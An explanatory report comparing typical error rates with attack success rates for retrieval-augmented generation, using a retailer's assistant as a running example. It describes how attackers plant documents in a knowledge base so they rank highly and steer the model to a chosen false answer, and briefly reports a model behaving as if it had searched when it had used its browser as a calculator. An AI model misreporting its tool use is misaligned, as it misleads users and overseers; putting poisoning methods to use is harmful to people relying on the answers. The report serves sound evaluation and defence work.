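# Reporting adversarial and typical error rates for retrieval-augmented generation

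## What the two error rates measure

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers each question using documents fetched for it, rather than relying only on its training. Search engines with AI summaries and many companies' customer-service assistants work this way. The fetched documents keep answers current and let the system use private files, but they also create new ways for it to get an answer wrong. Evaluators use two tests to measure these errors. One asks the system ordinary questions and counts the wrong answers. The other adds misleading documents and counts how often the system gives the answer their author wanted. The same system can score 5% on the first test and 80% on the second. Both figures look like error rates, so it is easy to quote one as though it were the other.

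### From question to answer

Suppose an electronics retailer runs an assistant for its customers, and someone asks it how long they have to return an opened laptop. The assistant searches a knowledge base, a collection of documents that includes returns policies, product pages, old announcements and support articles. The software has already split these documents into passages and turned each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts on similar subjects.

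When the question comes in, a component called the retriever turns it into an embedding too, scores the passages by their similarity to it and keeps the top few. *RAGStress* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026) kept five, and *Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) kept ten. Some systems add a reranker, a second model that reorders this shortlist and drops the weakest passages. The software then puts the remaining passages and the question into a prompt, and the language model writes its answer, "14 days, with the receipt." In what Korn calls agentic RAG, the model can reword the query and search again before it answers.

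In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) write retrieval-augmented generation as LLM(Q, E(Q; D)), where Q is the question, D is the knowledge base and E(Q; D) is the set of passages retrieved from it. If someone changes the documents in D, the answer can change even though the question, the retriever and the model stay the same.

### Where a wrong answer comes from

Most wrong answers occur without an attacker. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025), Leung, Belbahri and colleagues built a pipeline like those in commercial use and sorted its mistakes into 16 types by the stage that caused them.

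Sometimes the retriever misses the passage that matters. When the team asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, the best passage never reached the model because it referred to "the country" without naming it. Sometimes the retriever returns the wrong passage. No document gave the stock exchange on which a firm called Retail Emporium was listed, but several highly ranked passages mentioned New York, and the model answered with the New York Stock Exchange when it should have declined. Sometimes the model has the right material but uses it incorrectly. In a question about two companies' debts, it wrongly added two figures and reported a reduction of $50 million instead of $30 million. The laptop question could go wrong in the same ways. The retriever might miss the returns policy or return the policy for phones instead, or the model might apply the period for sealed goods to opened ones.

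An attacker, by contrast, picks a question in advance, the target question, and decides what the system should answer, say 90 days. He then gets a document into the knowledge base that will make the system give that answer. Zou and colleagues, who ran the first large experiment of this kind, mention editing Wikipedia if the system draws on it, publishing a web page if the system searches the web, or having an insider add a file to a company's own collection. For the retailer, a customer review or forum post might work if the assistant's software indexes it.

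The planted document must rank among the top few passages for the target question, or the model never receives it. It must also lead the model to the target answer. Zou and colleagues require the planted text to produce that answer when it is the only passage in the prompt, reasoning that it will then have a better chance of doing so alongside genuine passages.

This attack can work without any component malfunctioning. The retriever found a passage close to the question, and the model answered from it. Similarity scores measure how closely the subjects match, not whether the passage is true. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also covers other attacks, including tampering with the retriever and extracting private files. But 42 of the 64 attack papers in the survey start by corrupting the stored knowledge, which is the kind of attack discussed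 here.

### Two probabilities over different populations

The typical error rate is the share of answers that are wrong when questions are sampled from real use and documents are as users' queries find them. As a probability:

The *typical error rate* is the probability that the system gives a wrong answer to a question drawn at random from those users ask, with the current knowledge base.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked questions on which the system does what the attacker wanted:

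The *attack success rate* is the probability that the system gives the attacker's target answer to a question drawn at random from the target questions, when the planted documents are in the knowledge base.

Zou and colleagues estimate the second as the fraction of M target questions on which the system gives the target answer.

A tester who treats an ASR as an estimate of a probability must say which probability. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues make this argument about jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model past its safety rules, in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), and it also applies to planted documents. They say the tester must state a threat model with three parts: what counts as success, what distribution the attacker's goals come from, and what the attacker knows and may do. They also point out that the name "attack success rate" is misleading, because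 the rate counts goals met, not attacks that worked. If a tester tries ten planted documents one at a time on a single question and one of them works, the attacker has met one goal out of one, even though nine of the ten attacks failed.

The two rates differ in their questions, their documents and the event that the tester counts. Suppose the assistant retrieves both the genuine policy and the planted one, and replies that it cannot tell which applies. A strict judge (the person, rule or model that scores the replies) would record an error because the customer has no answer, but the attack has still failed. The attack success rate (ASR) is therefore not quite an error rate, even for the attacked questions, and the share of useless answers under attack can be higher than the ASR.

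What an ASR measures also depends on who chose the questions. Xu and colleagues separate attacks on a fixed list of known questions from attacks on questions nobody has asked yet, such as future questions about a certain brand. A success rate for the second kind covers a whole topic, so it is somewhat closer to what users asking about that topic would encounter. However, 14 of the 15 evaluation studies in the survey rely mainly on fixed questions, so most published ASRs describe a list that somebody picked.

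### One system, 5% and 80%

Suppose a retailer samples 1,000 questions from its logs, and staff find that 50 of the answers are wrong. The typical error rate is 5%. The retailer's security team then picks 100 questions, adds one planted document for each to a copy of the knowledge base, and gets the target answer on 80 of them. The attack success rate (ASR) is 80%.

These results are consistent because none of the 1,000 sampled questions retrieved a planted document, while each of the 100 target questions had one written for it. Without the planted documents, the system might answer about five of the 100 target questions incorrectly, assuming they are no harder than usual.

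Confusing the two rates can lead to bad decisions. If customers ask 100,000 questions a month, a 5% typical error rate means about 5,000 wrong answers. A manager who mistook the 80% adversarial rate for the typical one would expect 80,000 and might shut down a useful service. The opposite mistake is harder to notice and probably more dangerous. A manager who hears "95% accurate" may conclude that an attacker has a one in twenty chance of success, when an attacker who can get a document into the knowledge base has about a four in five chance. Neither test shows how many customers an attacker would mislead, because that depends on the exposure rate, the share of real queries for which a planted document reaches the model.

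The two rates also inform different decisions. The 5% typical error rate helps a company decide whether customers and staff should rely on the answers in daily use, and which answers to check first. The 80% attack success rate (ASR) is relevant to whether it should admit documents from untrusted sources and pay for defences. A retailer whose assistant searches only policies approved by its own lawyers could reasonably accept an 80% ASR, though it would still need to consider attacks by insiders. If the assistant also searches customer reviews, that ASR is a problem even if the typical error rate is excellent.

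### Mistakes that nobody planted

The retailer's knowledge base probably already contains false documents. Last year's returns policy may still be there, with a 30-day limit that no longer applies. Yang and colleagues list the usual sources of such faults: data-entry mistakes, conflicting versions, scanning errors and outdated material that nobody removed. Korn uses the term "organic corruption" for what companies face whether or not they have an adversary. This report uses "accidental corruption" to mean wrong, outdated or conflicting documents that nobody planted to mislead the system.

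On the same questions, accidental corruption probably does more harm than a clean knowledge base and less than a deliberate attack. In the prompt, an outdated policy can look much like a planted one, since both can be fluent, relevant and false. But nobody wrote the outdated policy to rank highly for a particular question or to discredit the correct version.

Errors caused by faulty documents belong in the typical error rate, because users encounter these documents in ordinary use. A team that cleans up the knowledge base before testing, or uses a benchmark with clean documents, will underestimate that rate. Lists of error types can also omit these errors. Leung and colleagues, for example, exclude both document faults and adversarial inputs from their 16 types.

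Inserting mistakes on purpose to test a system produces another number. Yang and colleagues did this with several kinds of error and present the results as a way to compare systems, not as a forecast for any deployed knowledge base. They also warn against treating accuracy on a mixture of clean and corrupted documents as worst-case robustness, because models partly recover when correct passages are still available.

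Whether a false document counts as planted or as accidental corruption depends on its author's intent, which can be hard to establish. Under this definition, a false news story is accidental corruption if it was written to fool human readers and a retriever happened to pick it up, but a planted document if it was written so that chatbots would repeat it. The text may be identical, so a tester who does not know where a document came from should record that its origin is unknown.

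### Worst cases, attacked questions and hard questions

An ASR is an average over the attacks tried, though people often describe it as the system's worst case. To find the worst case for the laptop question, the security team would need to know whether any document the threat model allows could produce the 90-day answer, and nobody can try them all. The team tried one document per question and averaged the results over 100 questions. A better document might succeed on the 20 questions where the attack failed.

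Apart from sampling error and mistakes by the judge, the ASR is a lower bound on the share of target questions on which some permitted attack could succeed. An ASR of 80% is therefore good evidence that the system is weak, but a system with an ASR of 3% may only have faced a weak attack. Some defences provide an upper bound instead, through a proof that no attack within a stated limit can spoil the answers to certain questions. Xu and colleagues caution that such certified accuracy cannot be ranked directly against an ASR, because the targets, budgets and assumptions differ.

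As the number of attempts grows, an average error rate moves towards a maximum. If one attempt works with probability p, then at least one of K independent attempts works with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, a 1% chance per attempt becomes a 98% chance over 392 attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, reports the two kinds of figure separately. For instructions hidden in outside content, it gives an average per query, on which the model resisted 99.79% of the time. For jailbreaks over several turns, it gives what it calls a worst case, in which the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all n attempts. This worst case covers only attempts made by OpenAI's own attackers, so a more skilled attacker could still do better.

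A challenge set consists of test questions chosen because they are hard, so the error rate on them is higher than in ordinary use. For example, OpenAI tests factual accuracy on conversations in which users had flagged errors, and warns that error rates there should be much higher than in production. A challenge set need not involve an attacker, and attackers can also target easy questions. The running example in Zou and colleagues is the question of who OpenAI's chief executive is, which any decent system answers correctly until someone plants a document.

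The adversarial rate can be much higher than the typical one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports both kinds of rate for one model, though for rule-breaking output rather than factual mistakes. On conversations chosen for their difficulty, 17.8% of the replies in the harassment category broke the company's rules. On a sample meant to resemble ordinary traffic, the estimate was about 0.056% of conversation turns, roughly 300 times lower. Difficulty explains only part of that gap, because the second figure is a share of all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with harassment. OpenAI also calls its method for the second estimate experimental. The retailer would create a similar gap if it tested its assistant only on questions that had led to complaints.

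## Measuring how often the system errs in ordinary use

A typical error rate describes a system together with its users and documents, so a tester has to specify all three before counting errors. For the retailer's assistant, the team first decides which users and which period the rate should cover. It samples those users' questions and runs them through the version of the assistant that customers use, with the same documents. It then defines what counts as one error, grades the answers, and reports separately how often the assistant declined to answer. Some of these choices can change the measured rate severalfold even if the system stays the same.

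### Whose questions, and when

"Customers" is too vague a population for the retailer, because customers ask about returning gifts in January and about school laptops in August. "Everyone who used the assistant in October" is specific enough. Anything the team leaves out of the logs also narrows the population. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They used only conversations from people who let the company use their data to improve its models, and left out enterprise accounts, temporary chats and anything with a file attached. They describe their rates as most representative of that filtered traffic. A retailer that dropped conversations with attachments might lose many of its questions about damaged goods, which may well be harder than the rest.

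Every instance of a question in the population should have the same chance of selection. If 300 customers asked how long they have to return a laptop, the question belongs in the pool 300 times, since a wrong answer could have misled 300 people. The team should also keep the earlier turns of each conversation, because a follow-up such as "and for phones?" can't be understood without them.

A purely random sample may contain few questions on a subject the company worries about. The team can sample that subject more heavily, provided it weights the results back:

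typical error rate = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₖeₖ

Here each w is a category's share of real questions, and each e is the error rate the team measured in that category. Suppose warranty questions make up 10% of traffic, and the assistant gets 14% of them wrong and 4% of all other questions wrong. The typical error rate is 0.1 × 14% + 0.9 × 4% = 5%. If the team tested 500 questions of each kind and pooled the results, it would report 9%.

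### Running what users get

The test should use the same model, prompt, retriever, reranker and settings as the live assistant. Companies often depart from this in their published tests, sometimes for good reasons. The factual comparison in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* had search on and reasoning effort at its maximum, which is probably not how most people run the model. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 for disallowed content without system-level safeguards to check the model's own behaviour. That is reasonable, but the results could overstate how much disallowed content reaches users.

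The knowledge base used for testing should keep outdated documents, such as last year's returns policy, if customers' questions still retrieve them. The evaluators should also save the documents as they stood when the assistant answered, or the grader may compare an answer with a later version. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) had this problem in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, a study of the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. For weather queries, the summaries gave temperatures and wind speeds from live feeds, and these numbers had changed by the time the researchers' software fetched the cited pages, often hours or days later. Only 48% of the claims in the climate category matched their sources, which the researchers attribute to their own method rather than to Google.

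### Claims, answers and major errors

The measured error rate depends on what testers count. Suppose the assistant tells a customer that she has 30 days to return a laptop, that she needs the receipt, that any branch will accept the laptop and that the refund goes to her card. Only the return period is wrong. Testers who count claims, meaning single checkable statements, record one error in four, while those who count answers record one wrong answer out of one. Others count only answers with a major error, which they must define in advance. For a retailer, a major error might be any mistake that would make the customer lose money or a legal right.

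OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports errors in two of these units for the same replies. The company took prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, left browsing on, and had a model with web access look for factual errors. It compared gpt-5-main, the fast model that answered most questions, and gpt-5-thinking, which reasons for longer, with the models they replaced.

| Model | Claims with an error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
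|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

In the same test, gpt-5-main's error rate was 26% lower than GPT-4o's when measured by claims and 44% lower when measured by answers with a major error. Both are fair ways to report the result.

The two columns are closer than one might expect. By OpenAI's figures, an average gpt-5-main answer contained about 6.5 claims, of which roughly 0.6 were wrong. If errors fell independently, about 48% of answers would contain at least one (1 − (1 − 0.096)^6.5). The reported 11.6% is much lower because it counts only major errors, while the claim rate includes minor ones, and probably also because errors cluster in a few answers. The share of answers with any error is at least 11.6% and may be far higher.

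Someone deciding whether customers can rely on the assistant will usually want the share of answers with a major error, because a customer acts on the answer as a whole. Padding an answer with true statements also lowers its claim error rate. If the assistant gives only the wrong return period, the rate is 100%. If it adds nine true sentences about opening hours, the rate falls to 10%, but the customer is no better off. Claim error rates are more useful to engineers who need to find which statements are wrong.

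In December 2025 OpenAI again reported error rates by claim and by answer, this time for GPT-5.2 Thinking, which it described as on par with its predecessors or slightly better. AIgazine, a news site, gives the rates as 0.8% of claims and 5.8% of answers. In the same comparison GPT-5 Thinking, the August model, scored 1.1% of claims and 7.3% of answers, so the like-for-like improvement in claims was from 1.1% to 0.8%. Comparing 0.8% with the 4.5% of claims reported in August would overstate the improvement as more than fivefold, because GPT-5 Thinking's own results had also changed since then. Its claim rate had fallen by three-quarters while its share of bad answers had risen by half, presumably because OpenAI had changed the prompts, the grader or the way it splits answers into claims.

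When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, it announced that the model made 52.5% fewer false claims than the previous model on high-stakes prompts about medicine, law and finance, according to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, a site that collects evidence on such announcements. In conversations where users had flagged a factual error, the reduction was 37.3%. Because both figures are relative reductions on selected prompts, converting them into a typical error rate requires knowing how often the older model erred on ordinary questions and whether the improvement carries over to those questions.

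### GPT-5 on SimpleQA

Later in the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reports results on a different set of questions, SimpleQA, which has 4,326 short factual questions. Without web access, gpt-5-main answered 47% incorrectly and 46% correctly, and gpt-5-thinking answered 40% incorrectly and 55% correctly.

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, designed SimpleQA to be hard. Human trainers wrote questions with a single, lasting answer, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and a second trainer had to reach the same answer independently. The question's writer could keep it only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong.

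SimpleQA is a challenge set built from questions that older models got wrong, so high error rates on it are by design. Its developers estimate that about 3% of the items are faulty. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) later cut the set to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified* to deal with wrong labels, repeated questions and an uneven spread of topics.

Switching off the web matters even more when judging a RAG system, because it removes the retrieval and tests only what the model remembers. At the request of the New York Times, the start-up Oumi put the same 4,326 questions to Google's AI Overviews, which can draw on search results. The summaries were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, according to The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of the Times article. Because Google's models differ from OpenAI's, comparing their results does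 not isolate the effect of search, but it does suggest that questions that are hard to answer from memory can be fairly easy to look up.

Oumi then applied the error rate to the 5 trillion searches Google handles each year and estimated tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. A Google spokesperson objected that the test "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google," which is correct about the sampling. The estimate also assumes that every search produces an AI Overview. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is 51 million. But Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery got an AI Overview for 13.7% of the queries they tried, and at that rate the figure would be about 7 million. This still uses an error rate from a challenge set, so the true number could be higher or lower.

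### Grading, and questions the system declines

Before grading starts, the retailer should write down what a correct answer must contain, and the graders should check each reply against the policy in force on the day. Human and model graders will both make mistakes. In OpenAI's test on ChatGPT prompts, human reviewers agreed with the grading model on 75% of claims.

Graders also need a separate grade for "I don't know". Wei and colleagues grade each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives an example of why the third grade should be reported separately. On SimpleQA, the older o4-mini was slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini, with 24% of questions right compared with 22%. But o4-mini got 75% wrong and declined only 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 26% wrong and declined 52%.

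The error rate also depends on whether declined questions are included in the denominator. Over all questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong on 26% and o4-mini on 75%. Over only the questions each model attempted, the rates were 54% and 76%, a much smaller gap. Users can use the first rate to estimate how often a question will get a wrong answer, and the second to judge whether to trust an answer they already have. If the retailer publishes the counts of right, wrong and declined answers, readers can calculate both rates.

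For a RAG system, it helps to split the declined questions further by whether the knowledge base contains the answer. If it doesn't, declining is the right response. If the returns policy is in the knowledge base but the retriever missed it, declining fails the customer, though less badly than a wrong answer would.

Answers that nobody could grade also need to be counted. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of AI Overviews on medical questions, identified 24,060 statements but could score only 12,175 against a cited source. Some of the others had no citation. The rest had at least one cited page that would not load, and none of the pages that did load supported the statement. The study reports the supported share of the scorable statements and gives the uncited ones separately. A reader who saw only the supported share would not know that it covered only about half of the statements.

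### Replaying old conversations through a new model

A retailer about to switch models has no logs of the new model's answers, but it can run its customers' logged questions through the new model before releasing it to customers.

Williams and colleagues tested this method on four releases in the GPT-5 series. They took a real conversation up to one of the user's messages, deleted everything after it, and had the new model write the next reply. A grading model then checked the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about tool use. They used the share of replies with a given fault as the forecast for that fault. After the release, they ran the same grader on live traffic and compared the rates it found with the forecasts. They measured each forecast's error by dividing the larger rate by the smaller, so predicting either double or half the true rate counts as a factor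 of two.

Among faults whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay correctly predicted a rise or a fall 84% of the time. On the kinds of disallowed content for which OpenAI also had a set of challenging prompts, replay predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the challenging prompts. This is strong evidence for sampling real use when the aim is to predict real use. For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that each fault would stay as common as in the previous model took much less work and did about as well overall. The team says this is because many of the rates had barely changed and replay had a fixed bias that mainly distorted the forecasts for those faults. Replay was more accurate for eight of the 11 faults whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

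GPT-5.4 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but live traffic had 35.2, a 21-fold difference and the largest error in the predictions. The team traces most of its large errors to differences between the test set-up and the live product, and calculates that with a perfect match its largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Anyone replaying questions through a RAG system faces the same difficulty, since the search tool and the documents have to behave as they do in production.

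Outsiders do not have OpenAI's logs, so the team also made forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users had agreed to release their conversations in return for free use of ChatGPT. Across three models, forecasts from WildChat differed from the true rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the WildChat test to five models. About 95% of the predictions fell within a factor of 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the true rate, so a forecast of 0.1% could mean a true rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 1.1%. Excluding disallowed content, the average miss was 3.6-fold, or 4.0-fold when the grader could not see the model's reasoning, as outside testers usually cannot. In six categories that the paper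 links to agentic use, where a model works through tools and many steps, the errors were about 37 times larger than in the rest. These include fabricated facts and lying about tools, which are close to what a RAG tester would most want to predict. Public conversations can probably help rank common faults in ordinary chat, but they are a poor basis for estimating a RAG system's error rate.

Replay also tests a new system only on questions that customers asked the old one. Customers who learned that the old assistant was useless on warranties will have stopped asking about them, but they might start again with a better model.

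### Testing a product from outside

Researchers who want to test a live product usually have to find or write the questions themselves. How well their results describe ordinary use depends mainly on the questions they choose.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery tested Google's AI Overviews under conditions fairly close to ordinary use. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, they collected 55,393 queries that Google listed as trending in the United States and typed each into Google from a fresh browser with no history. The searches returned 7,583 AI Overviews. They used a language model to split these into 98,020 claims and compare each claim with the full text of the cited pages. They found that 11.0% of the claims, or about one in nine, lacked support in those pages.

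Trending queries are real searches, but they are mostly about the news of the day. Just over half were about sports, and only 0.5% were about health, where the cited pages supported 95% of claims. Rare searches and those made all year round hardly appear. The authors acknowledge that their sample may not reflect the full range of Google searches.

An unsupported claim may also still be true. For 7.0% of claims, none of the cited pages that the software could read mentioned the point. Cited pages contradicted another 2.7% and disagreed with one another on 1.4%. Some overviews cite social media and video pages, which the team did not read. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cite them, the unsupported share would drop from 11.0% to about 5.3%. A claim can also match its source and be false because the source is wrong, so the share of false claims could be higher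 or lower than 11.0%.

The error rate also depends on whether it counts claims or whole answers. Only 41.9% of the overviews had support for every claim, so 58% contained at least one unsupported claim. This helps explain why a figure from Oumi's February test is so much higher than one in nine. Oumi found that 56% of the correct answers linked to websites that did not completely support them. The two tests used different questions and judges, but their results are close when both are measured per answer.

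Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested legal research tools sold by LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. Because customers' queries to these tools are private, the researchers put together 202 of their own, including bar exam questions, points on which courts disagree and simple facts about cases. They registered the queries publicly in advance so that they could not pick the ones that failed. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported something. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on just over one query in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on one in three.

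Twenty-two of the queries rested on a false premise. One asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on solar panels. The tools were most accurate on these queries, partly because the graders accepted a refusal here if it mentioned that no relevant sources had been found. Including these queries therefore probably lowered the overall error rate.

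The researchers deliberately chose a challenging mix of questions, which is a better reason for caution. They say their rate is not an unbiased estimate for all legal queries, whose real distribution only the vendors know. A hard set of questions is good enough for testing marketing claims that retrieval had eliminated hallucinations, as they were doing, but a law firm can't use the result to predict how many of its own queries will go wrong.

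The measured error rate also depends on how declined questions are counted. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had similar hallucination rates, but Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the queries accurately and Ask Practical Law AI only about 20%. Ask Practical Law AI either refused or cited no authority for 62% of the queries. With such incomplete answers excluded, nearly half of its replies contained a hallucination, compared with about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's. The study dates from spring 2024, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) warns that it appears to cover older versions of the products.

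The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight AI search tools on a much narrower task. Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar reported the results in March 2025 in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. They took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, gave every tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly.

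This is useful for a publisher to know, particularly since the test used excerpts that an ordinary Google search would trace to the original within its first three results. But few people use a search tool by pasting in a paragraph and asking where it came from. Some of the publishers also blocked the tools' crawlers, so declining may have been the best available response to some queries. A tool could fail this test often and still answer most questions about the news correctly.

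People soon repeated the result without describing the task. Fortune (2025) presented it as a case of "hallucinating," which it said happens to varying degrees in all large language models. The 60% error rate is for tracing excerpts to their sources, so someone who remembers only that AI search is wrong 60% of the time misapplies it to every question a user might ask. The retailer could produce a similar number by asking its assistant which policy document a given sentence came from, but its customers would have no use for the answer.

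## Measuring how often an attack succeeds

The retailer's team measured its typical error rate on questions from real customers. To measure an attack success rate (ASR), someone on the team has to play the attacker, and the result depends on what that person knows, can change and has time to try. Before planting any documents, the team should write a threat model, fix the number of documents and attempts, choose the target questions and decide which answers count as a success. It should then run the attack on a copy of the knowledge base and report how often the planted documents reached the model and how often they changed the answer.

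### The threat model

The retailer's team might write that the attacker wants the assistant to give a false returns period. He can post customer reviews and guess how customers phrase the question, but he cannot edit the company's policies or inspect the retriever, the model or the other documents. If the team also let him edit the policy page, he could replace the genuine answer. The ASR would then be close to 100%, and the team would learn little about the assistant.

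Researchers usually specify the attacker's knowledge of each component separately. In PoisonedRAG, Zou and colleagues assume that the attacker can neither read the knowledge base nor query the language model. They test a black-box attack, in which the attacker knows nothing about the retriever, and a white-box attack, in which the attacker has the retriever's parameters, as might happen if the retriever is public. Both attacks succeeded 97% of the time on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches.

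In both versions the attacker knows the target question word for word, which probably favors the attacker. *Confundo* (2026) reports that slight rephrasing can halve an attack's effectiveness. Zou and colleagues found a smaller drop, from 97% to 87%, when they reworded the questions after planting the documents. *Rag 'n Roll* (De Stefano, Schönherr and Pellegrino, 2024) assumes that the attacker knows roughly what users will ask but not their exact words. Its tests use reworded questions, partly because the models might remember the originals from training.

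### How many documents and how many tries

Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, ran the PoisonedRAG attack on a Llama 3 model that received five passages per question. They used 100 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which answers depend on more than one passage. The attacker's answer appeared in 60 of the 100 replies with one planted passage per question, and in 96 with five. A detector based on retrieval scores stopped 59 of the 60 successful attacks that used one planted passage, but none of those that used five.

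Readers learn little from a budget of five documents unless they also know how many passages the model receives. When Zou and colleagues planted five texts per HotpotQA question, the attack succeeded 99% of the time with five texts retrieved and 41% of the time with 50. The number of genuine documents that answer the question also matters. In a small test on 20 questions, De Stefano and colleagues planted six documents per question. The attack succeeded about 60% of the time with one genuine document in the knowledge base and about 45% of the time with four. The retailer may have only one page that states the laptop policy, so its assistant could be easier to mislead than one that searches all of Wikipedia.

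The team also has to say whether the attacker can see the assistant's answer and try again. In PoisonedRAG, the attacker can test each text up to 50 times on his own model, but he plants it without seeing how the real system responds. An attacker who can chat with the retailer's public assistant can see its responses and adjust the text.

### Choosing the target questions

A real attacker would choose questions where a false answer benefits him, but a tester needs a selection rule that others can repeat. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, drew 500 questions at random from each dataset and had a model invent a wrong answer to each. They dropped any question to which the untampered system already gave that wrong answer, then drew 100 from the rest. This prevents those existing errors from being counted as successful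 attacks, but it keeps questions that the system gets wrong in some other way. On Natural Questions, the untampered system answered only 82% of the chosen questions correctly.

Most of these tests use closed-ended questions, which have short factual answers that software can check. The retailer's customers also ask open-ended questions, such as which laptop they should buy. An attacker might care more about that question than about any returns policy, but an ASR measured on closed-ended questions gives little idea of how often an attack on it would succeed.

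### Which answers count as a success

Suppose the assistant replies that the policy allows 14 days but that one customer review mentions 90 days. Software that searches replies for "90 days" would record a successful attack, but most people would not.

De Stefano and colleagues dealt with this by sorting replies into four groups. They tested 119 questions with no planted document, with a planted document that simply contained the false answer, and with planted documents that several published methods had optimised to rank highly. The last column shows the results for the most successful of those methods in this comparison.

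| The reply contains | No attack | Plain planted document | Optimised planted document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the correct answer | 74.8% | 42.9% | 38.7% |
| Only the attacker's answer | 0% | 19.3% | 38.7% |
| Both answers | 0% | 18.5% | 19.3% |
| Neither answer | 25.2% | 19.3% | 3.4% |

The ASR for the optimised document is 39% if only replies that give the attacker's answer alone count, and 58% if replies that give both answers count too. Across the study's system settings, most attacks had an ASR of around 40% by the narrow definition and up to 60% by the broad one. Both definitions are valid, because a customer who sees both return periods may check the policy, while a program that takes the first number it finds might not.

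The choice of definition can also decide whether a defence seems to work. Dahal and Xiong scored the same replies, from their test with one planted passage, in two ways. By string matching, which counts any reply containing the attacker's answer, the attack succeeded on 60 of 100 questions both with and without a defence called TrustRAG. They then had a language model judge whether each reply endorsed the attacker's answer, which gave 35 successes without the defence and 11 with it, plus nine or ten undecided replies in each case. String matching had also suggested that the defence caused 20 new successes, but when Dahal and Xiong read those replies, they found that 14 mentioned the attacker's answer only to question or reject it.

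Zou and colleagues also used string matching, and checked it against their own reading of the replies. For PaLM 2, the Google model in their main test, the attack success rate was 97% by string matching and 98% by reading. For GPT-4, the rates were 97% and 92%. String matching is probably adequate for models that reply in a few words, but it is riskier with models that explain why their sources conflict.

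*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses string matching to count both correct answers and successful attacks. In one test with the defence on, 99% of GPT-5's replies contained the correct answer and 13% contained the attacker's answer, so at least 12% must have contained both. In another test, the defence removed every planted passage, yet 8% of GPT-4o's replies still contained the attacker's answer. Those replies cannot be successful attacks, and the team would have spotted them by running the same questions on a clean knowledge base.

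*Divide and Doubt* (2026) uses a stricter rule, counting an attack as successful only if the reply contains the attacker's answer and not the correct one. This could still count a reply that rejects the attacker's answer without giving the correct one, so the retailer's team should read at least a sample of the successes itself.

### Running the attack and reporting it in two parts

De Stefano and colleagues built a separate knowledge base for each planted document, so that a document meant for one question could not turn up for another. *ToxicRAG* (2026), which allows the attacker one document per question, puts all the planted documents in one collection. It counts any planted document as a retrieval hit, and acknowledges this as a limitation. Because models can answer the same question differently, the team should also repeat the run. Zhang and colleagues ran each test five times and averaged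 the results.

For every question, the team should record whether a planted document reached the model. If the system never gives the attacker's answer without one, the ASR is the product of two shares:

ASR = (share of target questions for which a planted document reaches the model) × (share of those on which the model gives the attacker's answer)

In the retailer's test, the attack succeeded on 80 of 100 questions. If a planted document reached the model on 90 of the 100, the retrieval share is 90%, and the attack succeeded on 89% of those 90. If one reached the model on all 100, the shares are 100% and 80%. The ASR is 80% in both cases, but in the first the retriever is already keeping out some of the planted documents. A report also needs to state the ASR's denominator. Jiao and colleagues divide by all the questions they tested, whether or not the retriever found a planted document.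 In the first case, a tester who counted only the 90 questions where a planted document reached the model would report 89%.

The retrieval rate of planted documents does not show the attack success rate (ASR). Zou and colleagues tried documents that matched the target question but contained no false answer. The retriever always fetched them, but the attack succeeded only 3% of the time. They also tried documents that contained the false answer but had nothing added to make them rank higher. The retriever fetched only 48% of these, but the attack succeeded on 69% of the questions because a single planted passage was often enough.

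### What 97% meant in PoisonedRAG

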